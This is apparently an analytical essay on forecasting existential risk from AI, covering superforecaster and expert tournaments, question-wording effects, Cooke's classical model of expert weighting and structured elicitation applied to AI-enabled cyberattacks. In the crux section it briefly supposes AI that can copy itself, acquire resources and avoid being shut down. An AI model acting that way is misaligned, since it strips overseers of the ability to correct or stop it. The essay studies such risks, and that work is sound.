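More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answers will help show whether forecasters who are accurate over two or three years are also accurate over eight, though forecasts for 2100 look much further ahead.

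### Eight weeks of argument

People may have disagreed because they hadn't argued enough. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in effective altruism. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

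At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said the arguments hadn't caused their changes. The Forecasting Research Institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they disagreed.

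The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that the sceptics gave this finding about a 1% chance and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

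A coherent person's present estimate must equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is. If METR makes no such finding by 2030, the sceptics' estimate should therefore fall to (0.1% − 0.01 × 1%) / 0.99, or about 0.09%. The answer to the question could change their estimate a great deal, but very probably won't. For the median pair of opponents, resolving one of the top cruxes would be expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points.

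Despite their different headline numbers, the groups made similar forecasts on other questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. They disagreed far more about timing. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

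The two groups disagreed partly because they chose different reference classes. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. In the earlier tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. This similarly suggests that such people may differ from others mainly in how fragile they think the world is.

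The project chose its 22 participants for their disagreement, so it can't show what experts in general believe. It does make a single combined figure hard to defend. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds is about 1.7%. The choice between these methods matters more than anything the participants learned in eight weeks.

### The expert panel's record on AI progress

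Since June 2025, the institute has regularly surveyed a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. On questions that let people express their uncertainty, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, and a median alone shows neither.

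In the late summer of 2025, the panel considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing fluid can lead to infinite speeds. Quanta Magazine reported that a mathematician at New York University and a colleague at Anthropic had announced AI-assisted solutions to closely related problems 12 hours earlier.

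One event can't refute a 10% forecast. It favours a forecaster who said 50% over one who said 10% by a factor of five, which is useful but not overwhelming evidence. The median also doesn't show that a quarter of the experts did better, giving at least a 50% chance by 2030.

The prize rules complicate the comparison. A solution must have been public for at least two years before the prize can be awarded, and the only prize awarded so far took more than seven. Many of the panelists who gave low forecasts said that this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible to meet, whatever AI could do. Some of the low forecasts may therefore have reflected the time needed to award a prize more than doubts about AI.

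But many of the same people thought that current AI lacked the creativity to solve such problems, and other groups without this excuse were at least as sceptical. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

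The panelists with high forecasts had often pointed to a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. OpenAI was the first to solve the problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, a little after that period. Even so, taking the statement seriously led to better forecasts than dismissing it as marketing. Todd finds a similar pattern more widely. Over the previous 18 months, company leaders had slightly overestimated AI progress, while superforecasters, the public and most experts had underestimated it.

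The panel's other forecasts of AI's abilities have usually been too low as well.

| Measure | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

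The programming result looks worse for the panel than it was. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five, which added only two to the group's total. The time-horizon forecast became outdated in a more ordinary way. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, three days before the survey closed, a new model nearly reached the level forecast for December.

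Forecasts of AI's effects on society have been more accurate so far, at least where people expected little to happen. Todd says most forecasters rightly predicted no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026. Shifting every AI forecast towards faster change would have made predictions of test scores more accurate and predictions about the economy less accurate.

Estimates of extinction risk from AI depend on judgements about what AI can do and how companies and governments will respond. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, examines a well-known set of predictions from 2021 about the following five years. The technical predictions mostly held up, but those about politics and culture mostly didn't. Someone who has been right about AI's abilities may therefore deserve more trust on what AI will be able to do than on how companies and governments will respond.

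### Estimates of catastrophe in 2026

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate medians for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The table also includes the experts' medians when no scenario was assumed and forecasts that AI models produced in September.

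| Source of the estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, no scenario | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 5% chance by 2050 of a disaster much less severe than extinction, which is still far below Hubinger's figure for extinction within a decade. The panel's poor record of predicting AI progress is a reason to give its rapid-progress estimates more attention than its overall estimate. Someone who thinks the experts have underestimated the speed of AI progress, but otherwise trusts their judgement, should raise their estimate of such a disaster by 2050 from 2% towards 5%.

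The fivefold difference between the scenarios doesn't mean that speeding up AI would multiply the risk by five. A world with rapid progress may also have weaker regulation or a fiercer race between countries, and the experts' answers would reflect those effects too. Alexander uses elections to illustrate the general problem. A party may be more likely to win when the economy is already bad, so a forecast of the economy after its victory doesn't show how the victory would affect it.

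The panel also considered a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it did happen, a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two suggests a chance of roughly 15% by 2031. Forecasts like this one can be checked in time to be useful, though they concern a much smaller harm.

The AI forecasts come from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched on September 11, 2026. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that AIRO takes the median answer of four leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each week, every model searches the web, reads sources and submits a probability with its reasons, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). For 2050, the estimates ranged from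 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so three of the four models must have given about 4.5% or more.

There is good reason to take AI forecasters seriously on ordinary questions. In July, a model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers language models close to the best human forecasters, having written a year earlier that they couldn't compete. By August 20, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a leading forecasting contest.

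That record has the same limits as a human superforecaster's, and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. The four models may add little independent evidence, since they can all look up the same published estimates, including the panel's. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between four people who had not seen each other's estimates.

The outlook also reports that when each model assumed faster AI progress than it expected, at the 75th percentile of its own forecast for the next six months, its estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. This conditional estimate deserves more caution than the main forecast. According to Alexander, AI forecasters did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier, and the experts he spoke to thought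 they still trailed top superforecasters.

### How the question changes the answer

All these figures depend on how the question was asked. The most extreme example is the institute's experiment with college graduates, in which a new question format cut the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by a factor of 600,000. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

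The experiment asked people for odds instead of percentages and also showed them examples of rare events first. A reader of the tournament announcement suggested a way to separate the two effects. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as the 0.0003% lifetime chance of being killed by lightning. Another would answer in odds after seeing common events, such as the 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails. If the first group still gave tiny numbers, the examples would be responsible for them.

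An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker for the tournament's participants because many of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That seems right, but even a much weaker effect could still matter. If the format changed superforecasters' estimates by a factor of only ten, that would exceed the sixfold difference between their 1% and the experts' 6%.

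Surveys of AI researchers show that wording affects forecasts even when the probabilities are not very small. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to two questions about automation. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every occupation instead, they gave the same chance only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should hardly be later than the first. A newspaper could accurately report either date as what AI researchers expect.

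The people who run a survey can also misread the answers. The expert panel's first report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the question had asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best match among three scenarios. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but also certain that 23% of panelists would wrongly call it rapid, should have answered 23% despite seeing no chance of rapid progress.

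The two numbers would be the same only in special cases, for example if everyone was sure to agree in 2030 about which scenario had occurred. The early wording also left out that panelists had to choose the closest scenario, even if none fitted well. Readers pointed out both problems in November 2025, and the institute changed the text within weeks. The corrected version says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Readers were able to find the mistake because the institute had published the exact question in an appendix.

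## How the Cooke classical model tests and weights experts

The classical model tests experts first and gives more influence to those who do well, whereas a panel's median gives every member an equal say, including those who are habitually overconfident. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the model at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s, and it is named for its resemblance to classical statistical tests. By 2018, analysts had used it with more than a hundred panels on subjects such as volcanoes, investment banking and public health, according to Colson and Cooke (2018) in *Expert Elicitation*. The model doesn't try to make experts agree, unlike the Delphi method, in which they revise their answers over several rounds of feedback. A newer procedure called IDEA combines the two approaches.

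### Scoring an expert's ranges

The experts answer target questions, which the study is meant to answer, and seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The seed questions should come from the experts' field, but their answers shouldn't be easy to look up. In a study of the Great Lakes, for example, one seed question was how much fish commercial boats had landed in 2006, a figure the US government hadn't yet published.

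An expert answers each question with three numbers. The expert thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. These 5%, 50% and 95% points divide the possible answers into four bins, with probabilities

*p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

The analyst then counts how many of the true answers to the seeds fell into each of the expert's four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, the observed shares *s* should be close to *p*. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the mismatch with a quantity called relative information,

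*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ),

which is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the shares move away from *p*. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert will have some mismatch through luck. If there are *N* independent seeds, 2*N* · *I*(*s*, *p*) for such an expert approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The accuracy score is the probability, under this distribution, that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least as large as that of the expert being tested.

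Suppose Fiona and George each answer ten seed questions. All ten true answers fall inside Fiona's 90% ranges, five below her middle number and five above. Six of the ten fall outside George's ranges because he made them much too narrow.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected share | Fiona | George |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% point | 0.05 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% points | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
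| Between the 50% and 95% points | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Above the 95% point | 0.05 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Relative information, *I*(*s*, *p*) | | 0.105 | 0.751 |
| 2*N* · *I*(*s*, *p*) | | 2.11 | 15.0 |
| Accuracy score | | 0.55 | 0.0018 |

For Fiona, the sum is 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.45) = 0.105. For George, it is 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.45) = 0.751. A perfectly calibrated expert would do as badly as George about once in 550 attempts.

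An expert also scores poorly for bias. If all ten true answers fell between an expert's 5% and 50% points, every 90% range would contain the truth, but the expert would score only about 0.001 because the guesses were consistently too high. With 20 seeds and the same shares, Fiona's score would drop to 0.24, because all 20 answers falling inside her 90% ranges would be weak evidence that the ranges are too wide. George's score would drop to about one in 700,000.

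Small differences between good calibration scores mean very little. A perfectly calibrated expert is about as likely to score 0.2 as 0.8, and the difference is only luck. With many seed questions, the scores of two such experts will differ by a factor of more than four about a quarter of the time. So although the score is good for identifying poorly calibrated experts like George, it is a poor way to rank well-calibrated ones like Fiona.

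Other researchers have tried scoring experts one question at a time with the Brier score. Cooke objects that someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads gets the same Brier score whether it lands heads 50 or 100 times in 100 tosses. This is true, but if every toss landed heads, an expert who had said 90% would score far better, so the Brier score would still show which of the two to trust. Cooke's score would also show that the expert who said 50% was badly wrong.

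### From scores to weights

An expert could get a respectable accuracy score by giving very wide ranges that are of little use. The model therefore also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.

For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's three numbers and the true answer, if it is known, and usually extends it by 10% at both ends. Someone who knew nothing else might spread their credence evenly over this interval. The information score measures how far the expert departs from that even spread. If *r*ᵢ is the fraction of the interval that the expert's bin *i* covers, the score for the question is

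Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ),

and the expert's overall score is the average over the questions. For quantities that vary by many multiples, the analyst can use a logarithmic scale.

Suppose the interval for one question runs from 0 to 100. Fiona answers 20, 50 and 80, which gives her an information score of 0.23. George answers 40, 50 and 60, and scores 1.15. If their other answers are similar, George is about five times as informative as Fiona.

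The expert's weight is then

weight = accuracy × information, if the accuracy score is at least α,

and 0 otherwise, where α is a cut-off. Fiona's weight is 0.55 × 0.23, or about 0.13, and George's is 0.0018 × 1.15, or about 0.002. If the cut-off excludes neither of them, Fiona has about 98% of the total weight and George has less than 2%, despite his impressively narrow ranges. Accuracy dominates because it often varies between experts by a factor of thousands, while information typically varies by a factor of about three.

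To choose the cut-off α, a computer tries different values. For each one, it combines the remaining experts' forecasts and scores the combination on the seeds as if it were another expert. It keeps the value that gives the highest product of accuracy and information. In one version of the model, each expert's weight stays the same across all questions. Under that version, a single expert received all the weight in 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed. A more common version reduces experts' weight on questions where they give wider ranges.

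The final forecast for each target is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their 5%, 50% and 95% points would be easier but can be badly misleading. If one expert gives a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities.

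The cut-off is also meant to encourage honesty. Cooke proved that, with a cut-off, experts maximise their expected weight in the long run by stating what they really believe, but the proof assumes a large number of seeds, and panels commonly have about ten. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Clemen questioned whether the method encourages honesty. In an interview in Nane and Hanea's *Building on Foundations* (2021), Cooke said that experts could in theory game the method but that this would be easy to spot. He recalled only one expert whose business interests seemed to be influencing the answers.

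### How experts score

The tests show that overconfidence is common among experts. Colson and Cooke examined 320 experts from the 33 studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015. If all of them had been perfectly calibrated, about 304 would have had accuracy scores above 0.05, but only 87 did. More than half scored below 0.005 and about a third scored below 0.0001, although they were established specialists answering questions about their own fields.

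In *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, Cooke and Goossens (2008) collected results from 45 earlier panels, in which 521 experts gave more than 67,000 probability distributions. They compared three forecasts on each panel's seed questions: the performance-weighted combination, an equal-weighted combination, and the best individual expert. Judged by the product of accuracy and information, the performance-weighted combination beat both alternatives in 27 cases. In another 15, it gave all the weight to the best expert. The equal-weighted combination scored highest in one case, and the best expert beat both combinations in two.

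Equal weighting was more accurate than the best expert in 25 of the 45 cases, but its ranges were usually wider. If several overconfident experts give narrow ranges in different places, the average of their distributions covers all those places, so it can be well calibrated even when none of the experts is. Performance weighting can lose this advantage. In a later study of child health insurance in Nebraska, it gave all the weight to one of the four experts, whose accuracy score was only 0.03, while the equal-weight combination scored 0.37.

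### Clemen's objection and the replies

These comparisons use the same seeds to choose the weights and to test the result, so they favour performance weighting. An expert who was lucky on the seeds gets more weight, and that luck then raises the combination's score. In a 2008 reply, Cooke called this the most important issue Clemen had raised.

Clemen tested the model by leaving out each seed in turn, calculating the weights from the remaining seeds and forecasting the missing one. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would win at least nine times by chance in about one of every five such comparisons.

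Lin and Cheng applied the same approach to more studies. In 2008 they looked at 28 and found a significant advantage for performance weighting. When they extended the work to 40 studies in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009), they found no significant difference between the two methods.

Cooke replied that leaving out one seed at a time is biased against performance weighting. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) explains the bias with a coin toss. One expert gives the coin an 80% chance of landing heads and the other gives it 20%. It lands heads five times in ten, so the experts have done equally well, each gets half the weight, and their combined forecast is 50%.

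With one tail left out, the remaining five heads and four tails are four times as likely if the first expert is right, so that expert gets 80% of the weight. The combined forecast for heads becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, leaving 32% for tails, the result it has to predict. Leaving out a head causes the same problem in reverse. Over all ten tosses, the combination appears to have given the actual results a probability almost 90 times lower than the original 50% forecast did.

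The bias in this example is real, but the example is extreme, because the experts are equally wrong in opposite directions and the coin lands heads exactly half the time. The example also shows a weakness in performance weighting. If leaving out one question can turn equal weights into 80% and 20%, the original weights must have depended heavily on which questions the organisers asked. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that removing one seed question can change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of three or more.

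Cooke's other reply is that many of the figures in Lin and Cheng's 2008 analysis differ greatly from the published ones, even before Lin and Cheng leave anything out. For a study of space debris, they gave performance weighting a score of 0.000006, while the published score was 0.25. In six of the 28 cases, Cooke couldn't tell which study they had used. This is a good reason not to rely on their results, but not all of the discrepancies lower performance weighting's score. For a study of sulphur trioxide, Lin and Cheng gave performance weighting 2.53, while the published score was 0.547. Clemen's figures, however, were correct when Cooke checked them.

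### Tests on separate seeds

A fairer test sets aside a larger group of seeds. Colson and Cooke used 80% of each study's seeds to calculate the weights and the other 20% to compare the forecasts. They tried every possible split (45 for a study with ten seeds) and averaged the results for each study. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*) later extended the comparison to 49 studies with 516 experts.

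| Analysis | How the seeds were divided | Wins for performance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One left out at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke, 2008 | Each half used to predict the other | 20 of 26 comparisons, from 13 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | 80% and 20% | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | 80% and 20% | 42 of 49 studies |

If the methods were equally good and the studies were independent, the chance of at least 42 wins in 49 would be less than one in five million. The real chance is higher because the studies aren't fully independent (six concern grants for child health insurance and four concern antibiotic resistance), but luck is still a poor explanation. Cooke helped to write both comparisons that used an 80% and 20% split. In an earlier analysis of 62 studies, published in 2014, Eggstaff and two colleagues tried every possible split, and their results also favoured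 performance weighting, but one of those colleagues, Thomas Mazzuchi, later worked with Cooke on the 2019 comparison. Replications by researchers with no stake in the method would make the results more convincing.

Performance weighting won overall because its ranges were much more informative, and this matters more than how often it won. In the 33 studies, its information score was about double that of equal weighting. But its average accuracy score in the 2019 comparison was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. With two test questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.56. Equal weighting came close to this, while performance weighting was probably somewhat overconfident.

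Colson and Cooke consider the loss of accuracy small, since the experts in one panel often differ by a factor of thousands, and they consider a doubling of information substantial. This is reasonable if a decision depends on a narrow range, such as how high to build a sea wall within a fixed budget. But multiplying the two scores is a choice about how much accuracy to give up for narrower ranges. Someone who mainly wants to avoid being surprised by an extreme outcome could prefer equal weights given the same results.

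The advantage also depends on having at least one good expert. When the best expert's accuracy score was above 0.5, the product of accuracy and information was typically 2.1 times as high with performance weighting as with equal weighting. Otherwise, it was only 1.2 times as high. In one of the 33 studies, on the effectiveness of surgical procedures, performance weighting did better than equal weighting on the full set of seeds but worse on seeds not used to set the weights, regardless of how many seeds the researchers used to set them.

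Performance weighting also improves single best guesses, though the scores don't reward experts for middle estimates that are close to the truth. When Cooke and colleagues averaged the experts' middle estimates with equal weights, the errors were typically 1.58 times as large as those of the performance-weighted combination. Part of this improvement came from averaging whole distributions instead of middle estimates. Averaging middle estimates gave errors 1.29 times as large as averaging whole distributions with equal weights, which leaves a factor of about 1.2 for the performance weights themselves.

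### Shuffling the experts

Equal weighting makes most sense if the differences between experts' scores are just luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by creating imaginary experts. For a panel of 15 people, they randomly assigned the 15 real answers to the first seed, one to each imaginary expert. They did the same for every other seed, then scored the imaginary experts in the usual way. They repeated the random assignment 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels.

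If everyone is equally skilled, shuffling should not systematically change the scores. But if some people are consistently good and others consistently bad, shuffling mixes their answers and leaves few imaginary experts with a good record. The real panel's average accuracy score should then be higher than that of most shuffled panels.

It was higher than in at least half of the shuffled panels in 42 of the 49 studies. In 20 studies, it was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels, while luck alone would produce only two or three such studies. This is strong evidence that real differences in skill persist from one seed to another. The test also avoids the data loss that comes from splitting the seeds into two groups.

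Cooke and colleagues go too far when they argue that rejecting the luck hypothesis also means rejecting equal weighting. Two experts may differ in skill, but ten questions may be too few to measure the difference reliably. Performance weights may therefore exaggerate the difference, and the shuffling test doesn't show whether that error is larger than the error from ignoring the difference with equal weights. The comparisons on separate seeds address that question, though with less statistical power.

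### Ice sheets and invasive species

One of the best-known applications is estimating how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Nobody can measure this in advance, but glaciologists can study existing ice and test their judgement on related quantities. An early panel had 10 experts and 11 seeds. Colson and Cooke's 2017 article gives the scores of equal weighting and both versions of the classical model on those seeds.

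| Combination of the experts' forecasts | Accuracy | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| One weight per expert | 0.40 | 1.55 | 0.62 |
| Weights that vary by question | 0.62 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The two versions have almost the same product, but the version with one weight per expert relied entirely on a single person, while the other drew on several. Their sea-level forecasts could therefore differ considerably, and the tiny difference in their products is a poor reason to choose between them. Equal weighting was already well calibrated, so the classical model mainly narrowed the ranges.

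A larger panel in 2018 had 20 experts and 16 seeds. Its organisers spent more time agreeing on the seeds than coming up with them. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights 560 times, leaving out a different set of three seeds each time. Eight experts received weight in at least one of these calculations, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. Each of those seven could therefore control the whole forecast or have no influence on it, depending on which 13 seeds were used. The researchers concede that their tests on separate seeds validate "the performance weighting method, but not a specific PW [performance-weighted] combination". A coastal planner has to use one specific combination, so they should ask to see how the forecast changes when individual seeds and experts are left out. Analysts who use the model run such checks routinely.

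Rothlisberger and colleagues' 2012 study of the Great Lakes shows what a client gets from the process. Ocean-going ships have brought foreign species into the lakes since the St Lawrence Seaway opened, and the researchers wanted to know the cost. There were no identical, uninvaded lakes to compare them with, so the researchers asked nine experts to estimate quantities such as the amount of fish caught and the number of days people spent fishing, both in the lakes as they are and as they would be without the ship-borne species.

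Thirteen seed questions covered real conditions in 2006. The most accurate expert scored 0.45, and the least accurate scored around one in a billion. The classical model gave 65% of the weight to one expert, 35% to another and nothing to the other seven. This combination scored 0.93 for accuracy on the seed questions, compared with 0.04 for equal weighting. Its middle estimates for the target questions were similar to those from equal weighting, but the equal-weight ranges were 34% wider on average.

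The performance-weighted forecast put the median yearly cost to sport fishing at $106 million, with a 5% chance that it exceeded $800 million. The medians for commercial fishing and water users were $5.3 million and $27 million. The researchers left out wildlife watching because the experts were too uncertain about it. They added the other three medians to get a total of $138.3 million a year, but the sum of the medians generally doesn't equal the median of the total. If large losses are more likely than the medians suggest, as they clearly are for sport fishing, the median of the total is probably higher.

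The researchers then estimated that preventing future invasions would save over $1.45 billion in 50 years, slightly more than the $1.41 billion that the seaway would save in transport costs. The uncertainty about fishing alone makes this difference far too small to settle whether to close the seaway. The estimates were more useful for judging cheaper measures that would recover their costs sooner, such as requiring ships to exchange their ballast water in the deep ocean.

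### From seeds to targets

The classical model assumes that experts who do well on the seeds will also do well on the targets. In the Great Lakes study, this meant assuming that people who could estimate the fish catch in 2006 could also estimate what it would have been if the seaway had never opened. Both estimates require knowledge of the lakes as they are, but the second also requires a theory of how invasive species changed them, and none of the seeds tested that.

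Researchers can seldom check this assumption, because people use the method when they can't observe the target. Colson and Cooke report that analysts later collected true answers to the targets in only two of the 45 older studies and in none of the 33 newer ones. In one of the two, on office rents in the Netherlands, five experts from an investment firm answered 16 seeds about average rents in large cities and targets about rents in the firm's own buildings. After a year, the true rents were available for 15 of the targets. Over all 31 questions, the best expert had an accuracy score of 0.82, while equal weighting scored 0.005. This result is encouraging, but the seeds and targets were unusually similar, and all concerned rents in the near future.

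When people doubt that seeds are relevant, Cooke's standard reply is to ask whether they would give equal weight on the targets to two experts, one accurate and informative on the seeds and the other wildly overconfident. Most people would not, because giving ranges that are too narrow is a habit, and someone who does it for familiar quantities will probably do it for unfamiliar ones too. The reply justifies low weights for overconfident experts like George better than it justifies a high weight for the top scorer, because an expert can have sensible habits and still use the wrong theory of the target.

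Cooke also calls the claim that seeds can't represent targets "just a bald assumption", but the claim that they can is an assumption too until someone observes the targets. Skill on one kind of question doesn't always carry over to another. Colson and Cooke warn against general-knowledge seeds, such as the population of Venice, because they don't predict how well experts perform in their own field. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions was likewise little help in deciding whose extinction estimates to trust.

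The obvious alternatives to seed questions have done poorly. In a review of six panels, experts' ratings of one another matched their years of experience and publication records but not their performance. Weighting experts by how often they are cited can produce combined estimates with very low accuracy scores. If the organisers can't find convincing seed questions, equal weighting is at least simple and has usually been well calibrated.

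Cooke and Goossens say that a question is suitable for expert judgement only if there are relevant theories and measurements, even though nobody can measure the answer itself. Their example is the toxicity of a chemical to humans. Researchers can't ethically poison people to measure it, but they can ask toxicologists about unpublished results in other species. Colson and Cooke, citing earlier work, add that predictive expertise may not exist when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave. For both reasons, it is hard to find good seed questions for forecasts of AI catastrophe.

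Even well-chosen seed questions test only an expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates, so they provide little evidence of how well that expert judges one-in-a-thousand risks.

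## Structured elicitation applied to AI risk

Several recent studies of AI risk use structured elicitation, often for narrower and nearer-term questions than whether AI will cause extinction. They have experts discuss and revise their answers to improve them, but don't use seed questions to weight the experts.

### Delphi and IDEA

In a Delphi study, a facilitator gives several experts the same briefing, and each privately writes down an estimate with reasons. The facilitator circulates a summary of the numbers and arguments without names, so that nobody defers to a famous colleague. The experts then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. RAND, an American research organisation, developed the method in the 1950s. Three rounds typically take three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). A risk assessment of five US nuclear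 plants took several hundred experts multiple years.

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first answers alone, giving four numbers for each question: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. The experts then discuss their answers and each make a second private estimate. They don't have to agree, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. Organisers can add seed questions and weight the experts by their scores on them, but IDEA also works without this.

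Discussion can clear up a misread question or bring up a fact that most of the group had missed, but it can't show who is habitually overconfident. Suppose five experts estimate a risk at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, then revise their estimates to 8%, 10%, 10%, 12% and 15% after discussion. They may have converged because someone produced good data or because they were being polite, and the final numbers would look the same either way. Seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know, would give some evidence about whose ranges to trust.

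### A cyberattack in four numbers

The most detailed attempt to apply IDEA to AI risk comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's fraudulent emails to espionage by a leading state. For each kind,

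yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies through a flaw in a public website. They steal data, encrypt the company's files and demand a ransom. The researchers first estimated the damage when attackers make little use of AI, assuming 10 groups, 200 attempts per group each year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success. This gives 128 successful attacks and $102 million in damage a year.

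The 6.4% is itself the product of the probabilities that an attacker completes each step, such as getting in, running malicious code, gaining control of more accounts and reaching other computers. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps worked. The researchers gave an attacker a 65% chance of moving between computers, for example, and a 90% chance of collecting valuable data. With nine steps that can fail, an average 74% chance of success at each is enough to bring the total below 7%.

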